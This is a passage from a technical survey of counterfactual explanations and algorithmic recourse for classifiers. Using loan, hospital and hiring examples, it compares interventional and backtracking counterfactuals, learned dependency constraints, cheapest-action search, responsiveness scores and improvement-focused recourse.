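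With $n$ features, finding one surviving reason takes at most $n$ such tests. The program starts with all the features. Whenever the test finds a more general reason, the program switches to it and tests again, stopping when the test finds none. Cooper and Bousdira, who use the same criterion to define fair decisions, admit that the high complexity makes their definitions hard to apply.

A program can avoid most of this work by checking only a sample of records, such as the training data. For $m$ records, finding a surviving reason takes at most on the order of $m^2n^2$ steps. The program needs only the classifier's decisions on those records, so the method works for a neural network that nobody can write down as a formula.

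However, a reason that holds in the sample may be false outside it. Cooper and Amgoud give a classifier that answers "yes" if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1 or if $f_3$ and $f_4$ are both 1. In their sample of six records, $f_1 = 1$ never occurs without $f_2 = 1$. For the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, $f_1 = 1$ therefore looks sufficient on its own, although it is not. The coverage criterion doesn't rule out this reason, because no other reason covers the same two records and at least one more.

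Coherence means that the reasons for two different decisions never both apply to the same input. It is guaranteed when the reasons are based on all possible inputs, because an input that fit both reasons would have to get both decisions, but it is not guaranteed when they are based on a sample. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal and an eagle not a mammal. If the sample contains no platypus, it might support the reasons "it gives milk" for the mouse and "it lays eggs" for the eagle, even though both apply to a platypus.

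Redundant reasons can also return. If every woman in the sample is pregnant, "woman" and "pregnant" cover the same records, so neither removes the other. Keeping only one reason from each such group removes the redundancy, but that reason may be "pregnant" rather than "woman".

### What coverage cannot settle

When two features always have the same value, as with two records of one income, their reasons have equal coverage. Cooper and Bousdira give the example of a classifier that uses $a$, where $a$ always equals $b$. Both reasons pass the coverage test, so the choice of which to keep is arbitrary. Only changing the input can show which feature the classifier uses.

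The criterion can also select a feature that is in no flip set. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an adoption agency that records whether a child is the same race as the first parent ($s_1$), whether the child is the same race as the second ($s_2$), and whether the parents are the same race as each other ($s$). If two of these are true, the third must be true. The agency accepts a couple if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both true, or if both are false and $s$ is true. When all three are true, changing either $s_1$ or $s_2$ on the form flips the decision, and changing $s$ does nothing. But among possible inputs, the agency accepts exactly the couples with $s$ true, so the criterion gives $s$ as the only reason. A programmer tracing the formula needs the first answer, $s_1$ and $s_2$, while a mixed-race couple needs the second, because it shows that the agency accepts no couples like them.

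Coverage also does not separate causes from correlates. One of Cooper and Amgoud's constraints is that the road is wet whenever it rains. If a classifier predicts a high risk of accidents when it rains or the road is wet, then on a rainy day the criterion keeps "wet road" and removes "rain", because roads also get wet in other ways. Here it keeps the effect and removes the cause, but in the pregnancy example it keeps "woman", which is a precondition of being pregnant. The criterion always keeps the more general condition, regardless of which variable affects the other. Cooper and Bousdira use a separate causal graph when they discuss which features to protect from discrimination. The criterion also concerns only the prediction, so a reason it keeps may have no effect on the actual outcome.

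The method's most serious practical limit is that it needs exact constraints. Cooper and Bousdira call logical constraints a special case of statistical correlation and assume that the user knows them in advance. If two features have a correlation of 0.98, every combination of their values may still be possible, and the criterion then removes no explanation that the ordinary definition of a sufficient reason would keep. A single exception can change the answer. If one applicant has a mortgage on her parents' house, the input with a mortgage and no home becomes possible. "No home" then no longer guarantees approval, and the mortgage alone becomes a flip set even for a search restricted to possible inputs.

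Constraints learned from data have exceptions. In 2022, Yu and colleagues extracted if-then rules that held for every training record. The rules were about 99% accurate on average for new records, but each data set had roughly 2,000 of them, so a new record could easily break several. The same group lists the rules that a shortened reason depends on, so that people can judge them. Their program finds these by removing one rule at a time and checking whether the reason still guarantees the decision. A lender can rely more safely on constraints that follow from the form itself, such as a total that equals the sum of its parts or a set of boxes where the applicant must tick exactly one.

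## Decide whether dependent features should move together

Most dependence between features is looser than a rule about which values can occur together. People with higher incomes tend to have more savings, but any combination of income and savings is possible. When an explanation changes one of them, someone has to decide whether and how to change the other.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's yearly income to their savings, both in units of £10,000, and approves anyone whose total is at least 6.5. Income is $X_1$, savings are $X_2$, and a structural causal model connects them:

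$$X_1 := U_1, \qquad X_2 := 2X_1 + U_2$$

People in this model build up savings of twice their yearly income. The background factor $U_2$ is whatever they have gained or lost for other reasons, and it averages zero. One applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 3, so the lender refuses her. To find out whether an income of 2 or savings of 5 would have changed the decision, we have four options for the rest of her record:

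- Hold every other feature at its actual value, which is an input change.
- Let the effects of the changed feature follow, but leave its causes alone. This gives an interventional counterfactual.
- Adjust the background factors that produced the original value, and let everything else follow from them. This gives a backtracking counterfactual.
- Impose a dependency learned from data, such as the average relation between the two features, savings = 2 × income.

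| | Income raised to 2 | Savings raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the rest fixed | (2, 3), refused | (1, 5), refused |
| Let effects follow | (2, 5), approved | (1, 5), refused |
| Adjust the background factors | (2, 5), approved | (1.8, 5), approved |
| Impose savings = 2 × income | (2, 4), refused | (2.5, 5), approved |

The applicant and the classifier are the same in every cell, but each column contains both decisions.

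### Setting a value and letting its effects follow

An interventional counterfactual takes three steps.

1. Infer the background factors from the person's record. The applicant's income of 1 means that $U_1 = 1$. Her savings of 3 are 2 × 1 plus $U_2$, so $U_2 = 1$. She has £10,000 more than her income accounts for.
2. Set the feature by replacing its equation with the chosen value, here $X_1 := 2$.
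3. Recompute the other features from the remaining equations and the same background factors. Her savings become 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and her total of 7 gets her the loan.

If we set her savings to 5 instead, the equation for income still applies. That equation doesn't include savings, so her income remains 1 and her total of 6 is too low.

The first step makes the answer specific to her. The learned rule in the table omits this step, so it leaves out her extra £10,000. It therefore gives savings of only 4 for an income of 2, and the lender still refuses her.

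*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) uses a three-variable example to show how far the answer for one case can be from an average. The equations are $X := U_X$, $Y := X + U_Y$ and $Z := X + Y + U_Z$, where the background factors $U_X$, $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ are independent and average zero. For a case with $(X, Y, Z) = (1, 2, 2)$, setting $Y$ to 3 leaves $X$ at 1 and raises $Z$ to 3. Among all cases with $Y = 3$, the averages of $X$ and $Z$ are 1.5 and 4.5. Setting $Y$ to 3 in every case would instead give averages of 0 and 3.

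### Tracing a change back to its causes

Backtracking leaves all the equations in place. For the applicant to have savings of 5, her background factors would have had to be different, and the new values $U_1^*$ and $U_2^*$ must satisfy $2U_1^* + U_2^* = 5$. Infinitely many pairs do. A natural choice is the pair closest to her actual factors:

$$\min\ (U_1^* - 1)^2 + (U_2^* - 1)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2U_1^* + U_2^* = 5$$

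The solution is $U_1^* = 1.8$ and $U_2^* = 1.4$. Her income is then 1.8 and her total is 6.8, which is enough. This means that if she had had £50,000 in savings, she would probably also have had a better-paid job.

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) shows that if the equations can be inverted, one of the solutions always matches the interventional counterfactual. In this example, that solution is the pair (1, 3), which puts the whole change into $U_2$. But its squared change is 4, compared with 0.8 for the closest pair, so a search for the smallest change won't return it.

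The answer depends on how we measure closeness, which the data do not determine. If a change in $U_1$ counts more than four times as much as an equal change in $U_2$, the applicant's income rises by less than 0.5 and the lender refuses her. The general definition from von Kügelgen's group therefore makes the choice explicit by requiring the modeller to supply a probability distribution over new background factors given the old ones.

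They don't want backtracking to replace interventions. For recourse, they agree that an action should change its effects but not its causes. They recommend backtracking to people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. In the psychological experiments they cite in support, people tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but most don't when asked about its effects. Backtracking also avoids inputs that break the causal equations, so its counterfactuals stay closer to real data.

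Their most practical argument is that backtracking requires less causal knowledge, because it depends only on how the background factors determine the features, not on which features cause which.

They also suggest starting from the decision and asking how an approval would most likely have come about. With the same squared distance, the applicant would have had an income of 1.75 and savings of 4.75. An ordinary search for the nearest approved point would raise both features by 1.25. Backtracking raises savings more than income because savings usually grow twice as fast as income in this model.

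#### How Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals computes the answer

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, extend the calculation to images and other complicated data. Their method, DeepBC, requires a known causal diagram without hidden common causes. It trains a separate neural network for each equation, using types of network that can also run in reverse, at least approximately. Running the networks in reverse on the original input gives its background factors $u$. The program then looks for new factors $u'$ that minimise

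$$\sum_i w_i\,(u'_i - u_i)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert F_S(u') - x_S^* \rVert^2.$$

The sum keeps the new factors close to the old ones, and the weights $w_i$ represent how stable each factor is. In the other term, $x_S^*$ is the target value of the changed features, $F_S(u')$ is the value the networks produce for them, and $\lambda$ is a large penalty for any mismatch. The program replaces the networks with a linear approximation around its current guess, solves the simpler problem exactly, and repeats. About five rounds are usually enough. Running the networks forward on $u'$ then gives the counterfactual.

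In 2023 the group tested DeepBC on handwritten digits, in a data set where thickening a stroke makes it more intense. When they asked for higher intensity, DeepBC thickened the stroke as well. The interventional method left it thin, which produced digits unlike any in the data. When they asked for a thicker stroke, both methods gave the same result, because thickness has no causes in the diagram.

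They then trained the networks with the arrow reversed. The answer to the question about thickness then depended on the choice of distance, which it should not. So requiring less causal knowledge is less of an advantage in practice than in theory. Backtracking doesn't use the arrows once the background factors are known, but DeepBC needs them to learn those factors.

The group also made 500 random changes to four attributes of celebrity photographs: age, gender, beard and baldness. DeepBC altered the background factors least, with an average squared change of 0.498, against 0.674 for the interventional method. But DeepBC minimises this quantity, and the group measured it with DeepBC's own trained equations. A version with a deliberately wrong diagram scored 0.504, so the measure hardly detects such errors. Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly enforce dependencies without equations for the background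 factors, and their evaluations have a similar weakness.

### What backtracking hides about the model

Backtracking changes several inputs at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one feature on the prediction. "With savings of £50,000 you would have been approved" is true of the applicant under backtracking, even though the lender would refuse her if she had those savings and her present income.

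The problem is worse when the classifier doesn't use the feature. Suppose another lender considers only income and approves anyone with at least 1.5. Backtracking to savings of 5 raises the applicant's income to 1.8, which flips this lender's decision too. Savings then seem to affect the decision even though the classifier doesn't use them, just as conditional Shapley values assigned credit to an unused duplicate of a feature.

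Kladny and colleagues say that DeepBC is meant to answer questions about the true variables, not about a model's prediction. A developer debugging a classifier therefore should not use it to find out which inputs affect the prediction.

It also weakens the case for using backtracking to contest decisions. People often contest a decision because of a wrong entry, which is the kind of value that breaks the causal equations. For example, if a clerk mistypes an applicant's monthly pay, it no longer matches the annual salary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that backtracking has no solution when the equations rule out the imagined case. They sketch an extension that allows some equations to break, but an ordinary input change handles the mistyped figure without a causal model.

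Testing the changes separately recovers the lost information. In the counterfactual that started from the approval, income is 1.75 and savings are 4.75. Entering only the new income on the form gives a total of 4.75, and entering only the new savings gives 5.75. Both totals are too low, so the two features form a flip set for these replacement values. For the lender that looks only at income, the same test on (1.8, 5) shows that the new income is enough and the savings are irrelevant.

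### Dependencies learned from data

Few lenders have causal equations for their features, so many methods learn the dependencies from past records. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2025), in *RealAC*, for example, match the joint distribution of each pair of features in the counterfactuals to the one in the original inputs. Three other recent methods differ in what they constrain and in what their authors measured:

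| Method | What it constrains | Data | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE (2025) | How far each feature is from the value that related features predict | 140 public data sets; email campaigns | Plausibility about 20% higher than without the constraint |
| FCx (2026) | Hand-written rules about one or two features, plus the covariance of every pair | Three data sets on income, one on law students | 2 to 13 percentage points more counterfactuals that obey the hand-written rules |
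| Conditional Gaussian network classifiers (2026) | Nothing extra; the classifier and the distance both include the dependencies | Banknotes, diabetes, radar signals | None for plausibility; the authors measured robustness and running time |

#### What each method enforces

DANCE comes from *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*. It uses a graph whose arrows state which features predict which others, and either an algorithm or an expert can supply it. In its linear version, the penalty for a counterfactual $x'$ is

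$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}\Bigl(x'_i - \sum_{p \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} w_{p \to i}\,x'_p\Bigr)^2,$$

where $V$ is the set of features, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ contains the features with an arrow to feature $i$, and the $w$ are the learned weights. (Another version divides the features into ranges and uses a table of conditional probabilities, so it can also represent forbidden combinations.) The search weighs this penalty against distance, the number of changed features and the variety of the explanations.

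In the loan example, the savings term of the penalty is zero when savings are exactly twice income. It therefore pulls the applicant's savings towards that typical ratio and away from her extra £10,000. The counterfactual becomes more typical, but not necessarily more accurate about her.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals. Hand-written rules require, for instance, that age never decreases and that anyone who gains education also gets older. A standard causal discovery algorithm supplies a graph of the other dependencies. During training, a penalty pushes the covariance of connected features above a threshold and the covariance of unconnected features towards zero.

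As printed, this penalty doesn't match what a causal graph implies. In the earlier example of a common cause, job loss makes income and debt correlated, and realistic counterfactuals should preserve that correlation. But the graph has no arrow between income and debt, so the penalty pushes their covariance towards zero. There is an arrow between job loss and income, but they are negatively related, and a positive threshold penalises that relationship too. Covariance is also a property of a group of counterfactuals, so the penalty doesn't tie one person's income to that person's other features.

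*Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* needs no added penalty, but it works only for its own kind of classifier. That classifier describes each class by a network in which every feature is a weighted sum of related features plus normally distributed noise. The search measures distance with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the original class. In its best-known form, called the Mahalanobis distance, this is

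$$d(x, x')^2 = (x' - x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x' - x).$$

Under such a distance, a change is larger if it goes against the usual pattern. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ both have variance 1 in the loan example, raising only savings by 2 gives a squared distance of 4. Also raising income by 0.8 reduces the squared distance to 0.8. The search therefore tends to move both features.

These are the same figures that backtracking gave, and this is no coincidence. When the equations are linear, dividing each squared change in a background factor by that factor's variance gives exactly the Mahalanobis distance. A lender with such data could therefore backtrack using only a covariance matrix and no causal diagram. (The experiments in the Gaussian network paper use a variant that takes the largest rescaled change instead of summing squares.)

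#### How much the gains prove

The DANCE experiments compared the full method with a version that lacked the dependency penalty, using classifiers trained on 140 data sets. With the penalty, plausibility was about 20% higher, but the explanations changed more features and were less varied, and the classifier's probability for the desired class was 10% lower. The plausibility score was the penalty itself, computed with a graph learned from the data, so the experiments show that the search can satisfy its constraint but not that people would find the results more realistic.

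The same paper describes a trial with an email marketing company, whose experts helped draw the graph. The classifier had labelled 5,000 campaigns as poor, and DANCE found a change that flipped the label for 65% of them. About 84% of its explanations changed a single feature, and the sending hour changed most often. The dependencies rarely made features move together, though they may have excluded unsuitable combinations. The classifier was only 67% accurate, and the trial did not measure whether more people opened the emails.

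For FCx, the main score is the share of counterfactuals that obey the hand-written rules, and the method trains on those same rules. With the two-feature rule, the scores ranged from 83% to 95%, and the nearest competitor was between 2 and 16 points behind. To see what the learned dependencies add, one has to compare the full method with a version that lacks only them:

| Data set | Without learned dependencies | With them |
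|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Census (income) | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| Law School | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| Folktables (income) | 71.2% | 84.3% |

Except on Folktables, these gains are no larger than the variation from changing the significance threshold of the algorithm that draws the graph. When Markou and colleagues varied that threshold, feasibility had a standard deviation of 2.6 to 3.8 points. The score also covers only two features, such as age and education, so it doesn't measure whether the other dependencies hold.

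The Gaussian network experiments tested whether an explanation stays valid when someone carries it out with small errors. The solutions remained valid over at least 98% of the intended margin of error, with or without dependencies between features. Including dependencies made one of the two solution methods far slower. On the diabetes data, its average time rose from about 2 seconds to over 14 minutes, while the other method stayed below a tenth of a second. The experiments did not test other counterfactual methods or measure plausibility. The paper also warns that when the two classes are far apart, a counterfactual may land where there are few real cases.

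### When the dependence comes from a common cause

Suppose now that income doesn't affect savings at all. Family wealth, $W$, helps people into well-paid jobs and also provides their savings, while they spend everything they earn:

$$X_1 := W, \qquad X_2 := 2W + U_2$$

If $W$ varies as $U_1$ did, the lender's records look the same as before. Any method that learns dependencies from those records will again move income and savings together. Backtracking does so too, because an income of 2 implies that $W = 2$, which gives the applicant savings of 5 and a loan. But if she gets a raise, her family's wealth and her savings don't change. Her real record becomes (2, 3), with a total of 5, and the lender refuses her.

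Backtracking requires less causal knowledge, but it cannot distinguish an effect from a correlate. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this limitation is unavoidable. If two causal models produce the same features from the same background factors, they have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their causal arrows differ.

They illustrate the difference with a captain who signals two riflemen to shoot a prisoner. Both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if one rifleman had held his fire? If we change only that rifleman's action, perhaps because his gun jammed, the other still shoots and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, he can only have held his fire because the captain gave no signal, so neither man shoots and the prisoner lives.

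The DANCE paper probably contains a real case of a common cause. In its graph learned from wine data, more residual sugar lowers the alcohol content, so a counterfactual that raises the sugar without lowering the alcohol counts as implausible. But yeast turns sugar into alcohol, so both values depend on how far the fermentation went. A winemaker who sweetens a finished wine raises its sugar and barely changes its alcohol content.

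The DANCE and Gaussian network papers warn readers not to interpret their graphs as causal. Markou and colleagues call their learned constraints causal, although the penalty does not depend on the direction of the arrows.

If the applicant wants to know what approved people with a similar background look like, income and savings should move together, even if they are related only through a common cause. A constraint based on a common cause misleads her if she is asking how the classifier treats her form or planning a real-world change.

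When nobody knows whether savings would rise with income, the lender can hold savings at 3 and tell the applicant that she needs an income of 3.5. As in Beckers's loan example, any extra savings would only help her. If the dependent feature were debt, the lender would have to check the decision with debt both unchanged and increased.

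## Choose features a person can act on

A nearest counterfactual describes a slightly different applicant whom the lender would have approved. Karimi and colleagues argued in 2020 that the differences between the two applicants should not be read as instructions, because changing one feature often changes others, and an ordinary search does not account for those effects.

### Why the listed features are not instructions

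Their example is a loan application, which Beckers later reused. The applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and saves 30% of her salary. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. A search over input changes gives her two options, a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But a salary of $85,000 is enough, because it also raises her balance to $28,000, so the raise in the explanation is two and a half times as large as necessary.

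That advice would at least have worked. In another of their examples, an agricultural team wants a higher predicted yield from its rice paddy and can choose only where to plant. An explanation might recommend a higher site with the temperature unchanged. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield at the new site may be no better.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the listed features is guaranteed to work if none of the features the person changes affects any other feature, because she then ends up with exactly the record in the explanation. The bank balance meets this condition, since nothing else in the model depends on it, but the salary does not. (Beckers's "Independence", under which no feature causes any other, is stricter.) Karimi and colleagues also call the condition necessary, but it is necessary only for reaching that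 exact record. With a salary of $100,000, the applicant would have a balance of $32,500 instead of $25,000, and she would still get the loan.

She could also reach the exact record by blocking the effects, for instance by spending what she would have saved from her raise. Blocking an effect can be difficult or impossible, but an ordinary distance adds nothing for it, because the balance is the same in both records.

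### Search for the cheapest action

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

$$\arg\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_A) \neq h(x),\quad x_A \in P,\quad A \in F$$

Here $A$ is a set of features to change and their new values, and $F$ contains the actions that are feasible for this person. The three-step calculation for interventional counterfactuals gives $x_A$, the record she would have after carrying out $A$, including all its effects. As before, $P$ contains the plausible inputs. The cost includes only the changes she makes herself, but the classifier's decision also depends on the effects of those changes.

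The search also considers any feasible and successful action taken from a nearest counterfactual, so the action it selects never has a higher cost than that one. But the cost function still depends on the choice of units. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range, which makes the extra $5,000 in the bank count about twice as much as the $10,000 raise. In plain dollars, it would count half as much, and the search would select the increase in the bank balance.

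Their 2020 experiment with real data used four features from the German credit records: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. They fitted the structural equations by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual changed only his age, to 38, so he would have had to wait six years. The action that required the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. It required 42% less effort than the nearest counterfactual. For 50 refused applicants, the nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the least-effort actions when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

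The direction of this result was guaranteed, so only the size of the difference is informative. The experiment also assumed that the fitted equations were true, and nobody tested whether the actions would have had the predicted effects.

### Actions, consequences and time

When features affect one another, a feature can change even if a person cannot change it directly. Paying off a debt may raise someone's credit score, so the score can change in the record $x_A$, but it never belongs in the list of actions. Race cannot change at all. Karimi and colleagues also rule out changes to anything that affects a fixed feature, so a search that holds race fixed must also hold birthplace fixed.

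The same feature can also change in different ways. Suppose the applicant's salary rises to $80,000 and a relative gives her $2,500. If she keeps saving as before, the raise adds $1,500 to her balance and the gift adds $2,500, which brings the balance to $29,000 and her total to exactly 225,000. If a search instead replaces the equation for her balance with a fixed value of $27,500, it leaves out the savings from her raise, and the lender refuses her. Replacing the equation makes more sense for the rice growers, who could build a greenhouse that keeps the temperature constant at any altitude.

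Some actions change several features at once. Taking a better-paid job raises income but may also reset the length of employment to zero. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work. A lender that lists income as a feature to change should check whether the actions that raise it also change other features.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) adds that actions take time to have effects. If the applicant gets a $10,000 raise and saves 30% of it, she needs a year to save the $3,000 her loan depends on. If she reapplies after a month, the lender will refuse her again. Beretta includes this delay in the cost of an action and warns that ignoring it can worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. He also argues that effort is subjective, and he describes a tool that lets people try out changes themselves instead of relying on one cost function for everybody.

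### Score features by how often a change works

US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Many lenders list the features with the highest importance scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME, without giving target values. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) proposes instead listing features whose change could get the person approved.

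A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains every allowed change to feature $j$, together with its effects on other features. In their example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor:

| Feature | Possible new values | Decisions | Score |
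|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1, 0 | approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | yes | approve | 1 |
| Age | none | none | 0 |

A score above zero means that some change to this feature alone is enough to change the decision. If every feature scores zero, either the person has to act on several together or nothing she can do will help. The second case occurs, for example, when a model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings.

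In 2024, Cheon and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three credit data sets. With a logistic regression on home-equity loan data, 41.0% of refused applicants could get approval by acting on one feature, 36.8% needed to act on at least two, and 22.2% had no way to get approval. Across all the models, the share with no way to get approval ranged from 0.2% to 53.1%.

For the same logistic regression, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that could get the person approved. These figures make both methods look worse than they are, because no list of separate features could have helped 59% of the applicants. Among those whom a list could help, SHAP's lists included a useful feature for about 55% and LIME's for 18%. Removing the features that nobody can change from SHAP's ranking raised its share to 72%. On the German credit data, none of SHAP's lists included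 a useful feature, although such a feature existed for 74.2% of refused applicants.

The score depends on which changes count as possible. If every raise up to $100,000 is equally likely for Karimi and colleagues' applicant, 90% of raises take her salary to $85,000 or more, so salary scores 0.9. If her savings did not respond to the raise, salary would score 0.75. If the largest possible raise is $20,000, the two scores fall to 0.5 and 0. The score also does not measure effort. Finding a guarantor scores 1 in the table, but it may be impossible for someone without well-off relatives.

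Even a responsive feature can mislead if the lender doesn't say how far to change it and in which direction. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit. A boosted-tree model would have approved this person at 66% or at less than 50.4%, but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model named even one feature where any change past some threshold, in the direction most people would expect, would lead to approval. A letter should therefore state a target value. But if the target is a lower income, the lender should fix the model before advising anyone.

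### Act on causes of the outcome

Getting a favourable prediction is not the same as getting a favourable outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call the former "acceptance" and the latter "improvement". They imagine a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate only if a classifier predicts that they don't have Covid:

vaccination → infection → symptoms

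The classifier predicts infection from vaccination and symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the prediction but is still infected. The search that Karimi and colleagues propose can also recommend cough drops, because its causal model covers how features affect one another but leaves out the infection. Making the classifier rely less on symptoms would discourage this, but it would also make the predictions less accurate, so König and colleagues change the advice instead of the classifier.

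They define the improvement confidence of an action $a$ as the probability of a good outcome after it:

$$\gamma(a) = \Pr(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a), x)$$

The search then finds the action that takes the least effort among those whose confidence reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. Treating symptoms does not raise $\gamma$, so if every action takes some effort, the search recommends acting only on causes of the outcome, such as vaccination.

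Computing $\gamma$ for one person requires the structural equations. Nobody knows yet whether this visitor is infected, so the calculation averages over both possibilities, weighted by their probability given the visitor's record. If only the causal diagram is known, $\gamma$ becomes an average over people who share the features that the action cannot affect. For vaccination, that might be everyone with the same postcode, whatever their symptoms.

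#### From improvement to acceptance

The person still needs the classifier to notice the improvement. Cough drops break the link between symptoms and infection on which the classifier relies. Acting on a cause leaves such links intact, so a classifier that predicted as well as possible before the action stays accurate after it. König and colleagues prove that its average score in the group then equals $\gamma$, provided that no hidden common causes exist and that the new records resemble some in the training data. (For advice based on one person's equations, the guarantee needs a special predictor that also takes the earlier record and the action into account.)

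This gives a lower limit on the share of people who get accepted, $\eta$. Accepted people score at most 1, and rejected people score at most the threshold $t$. The average score $\gamma$ is therefore at most $\eta + t(1 - \eta)$, and so

$$\eta \geq \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% get accepted. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the guarantee drops to 50%.

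#### Results and costs

They tested their method in four simulations, with 10 runs of 200 people each. One simulated employer predicts whether programmers have senior-level skills from their experience, their degree and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Experience and education cause skill, and skill causes the activity. The table shows averages from the 2022 version of *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, with a target of 95% for the last two methods in each setting:

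| Setting and method | Good outcome | Accepted | Accepted by a retrained model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All features cause the outcome** | | | | |
| Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| Cheapest action for acceptance | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| Cheapest action for improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| **One feature is an effect** | | | | |
| Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
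| Cheapest action for acceptance | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Cheapest action for improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| **Programming skill** | | | | |
| Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Cheapest action for acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Cheapest action for improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

Methods that aimed at acceptance recommended only that programmers build up their GitHub profiles, for instance by uploading more changes to their code. Becoming a better programmer required a degree or more experience, and its cost under the researchers' cost function was about a hundred times that of the lowest-cost way to get accepted. The ratio reflects how that function is set, with a cost of 0.0001 for each additional upload and 5 for each additional unit of experience.

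The figures from König and colleagues are milder than their claim that other models are unlikely to accept people whose actions were aimed at acceptance. Retrained models accepted 60% to 76% of these people, and in the Covid simulation they accepted practically everyone who followed a nearest counterfactual. Still, advice aimed at improvement was clearly more robust in the three settings above.

#### Does this ask too much?

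König and colleagues argue that explanations should recommend changes that make an applicant a better borrower, not changes that only trick the classifier, even if the applicant only asked how to get the loan. A lender who promises to honour tricks commits itself to wrong decisions. Without such a promise, people may put effort into a trick that stops working when the lender updates the classifier, whereas any accurate classifier will recognise a real improvement. König and colleagues accept, however, that tricking a classifier may be justified if the classifier serves a morally questionable purpose.

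Their results also show that the method requires more of people because it sets a higher target. When all features cause the outcome, there are no effects to manipulate, yet the cost was 4.08 for improvement and only 2.44 for acceptance. The classifier accepts anyone whose chance of a good outcome is at least 50%, while the search required a 95% chance for people the classifier had rejected. A lower target would be fairer to them but would weaken the guarantee, which disappears at 50%.

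A person the classifier has misjudged may have nothing to improve. For example, a visitor might appear high-risk only because of a spurious dependence between infection and country of origin. König and colleagues would also tell the visitor that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk, so that they can contest the decision. A loan applicant could similarly benefit from hearing both the easiest change that satisfies the lender's rule and the easiest one that makes repayment likely, but whoever writes the explanation decides whether to include both.

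### Why the Markov blanket is not a list of actions

An outcome's Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes all others uninformative about the outcome. In a causal diagram, it consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, propose using this blanket to choose features. They consider lenders that ask applicants for information one item at a time, because each item takes time or effort to provide or reduces the applicant's privacy. Their method picks the next feature by its value for explanations relative to this burden.

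At each stage, it sorts the features into three groups:

- Known blanket features whose change would flip the decision supply counterfactual explanations.
- Blanket features that are still unknown, or that cannot flip the decision at present, may become useful later.
- Features outside the blanket are irrelevant to the decision.

A feature can move between groups as the lender learns more. The suppressor in the blood-pressure example does so:

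disease → blood pressure ← age

Age is in the disease's Markov blanket because age and the disease both affect blood pressure, but age can change the diagnosis only once the doctor knows the patient's blood pressure.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu prove that changing features outside the Markov blanket never flips a decision, assuming the model uses only features in the blanket. A classifier trained on all features may also use features outside it. Exact duplicates also violate the proof's assumptions. If a form records both annual and monthly salary, either can replace the other, so the blanket is not unique.

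In tests on seven financial and medical data sets, the method needed substantially fewer features than earlier ways of gathering information and was about as accurate. The blanket is therefore a good guide to what a lender should ask, but a poor one to what an applicant should do, because it includes effects as well as causes. In the hospital example, it contains both vaccination and symptoms, so it allows the cough drops. Galwaduge and Samarabandu suggest that their method leaves less room for manipulation because it picks more relevant features. But an effect can be highly relevant to a prediction and still be easy to manipulate, as the programmers' GitHub profiles were.

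The blanket also omits some useful actions, such as taking a training course that raises income. Once the lender knows the applicant's income, knowing about the course doesn't help it predict repayment, so the course is outside the blanket. For advice, one would keep the direct causes of the outcome, add whatever affects those causes, and drop the rest, which requires knowing which variables cause which.

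### When nobody knows the causal graph

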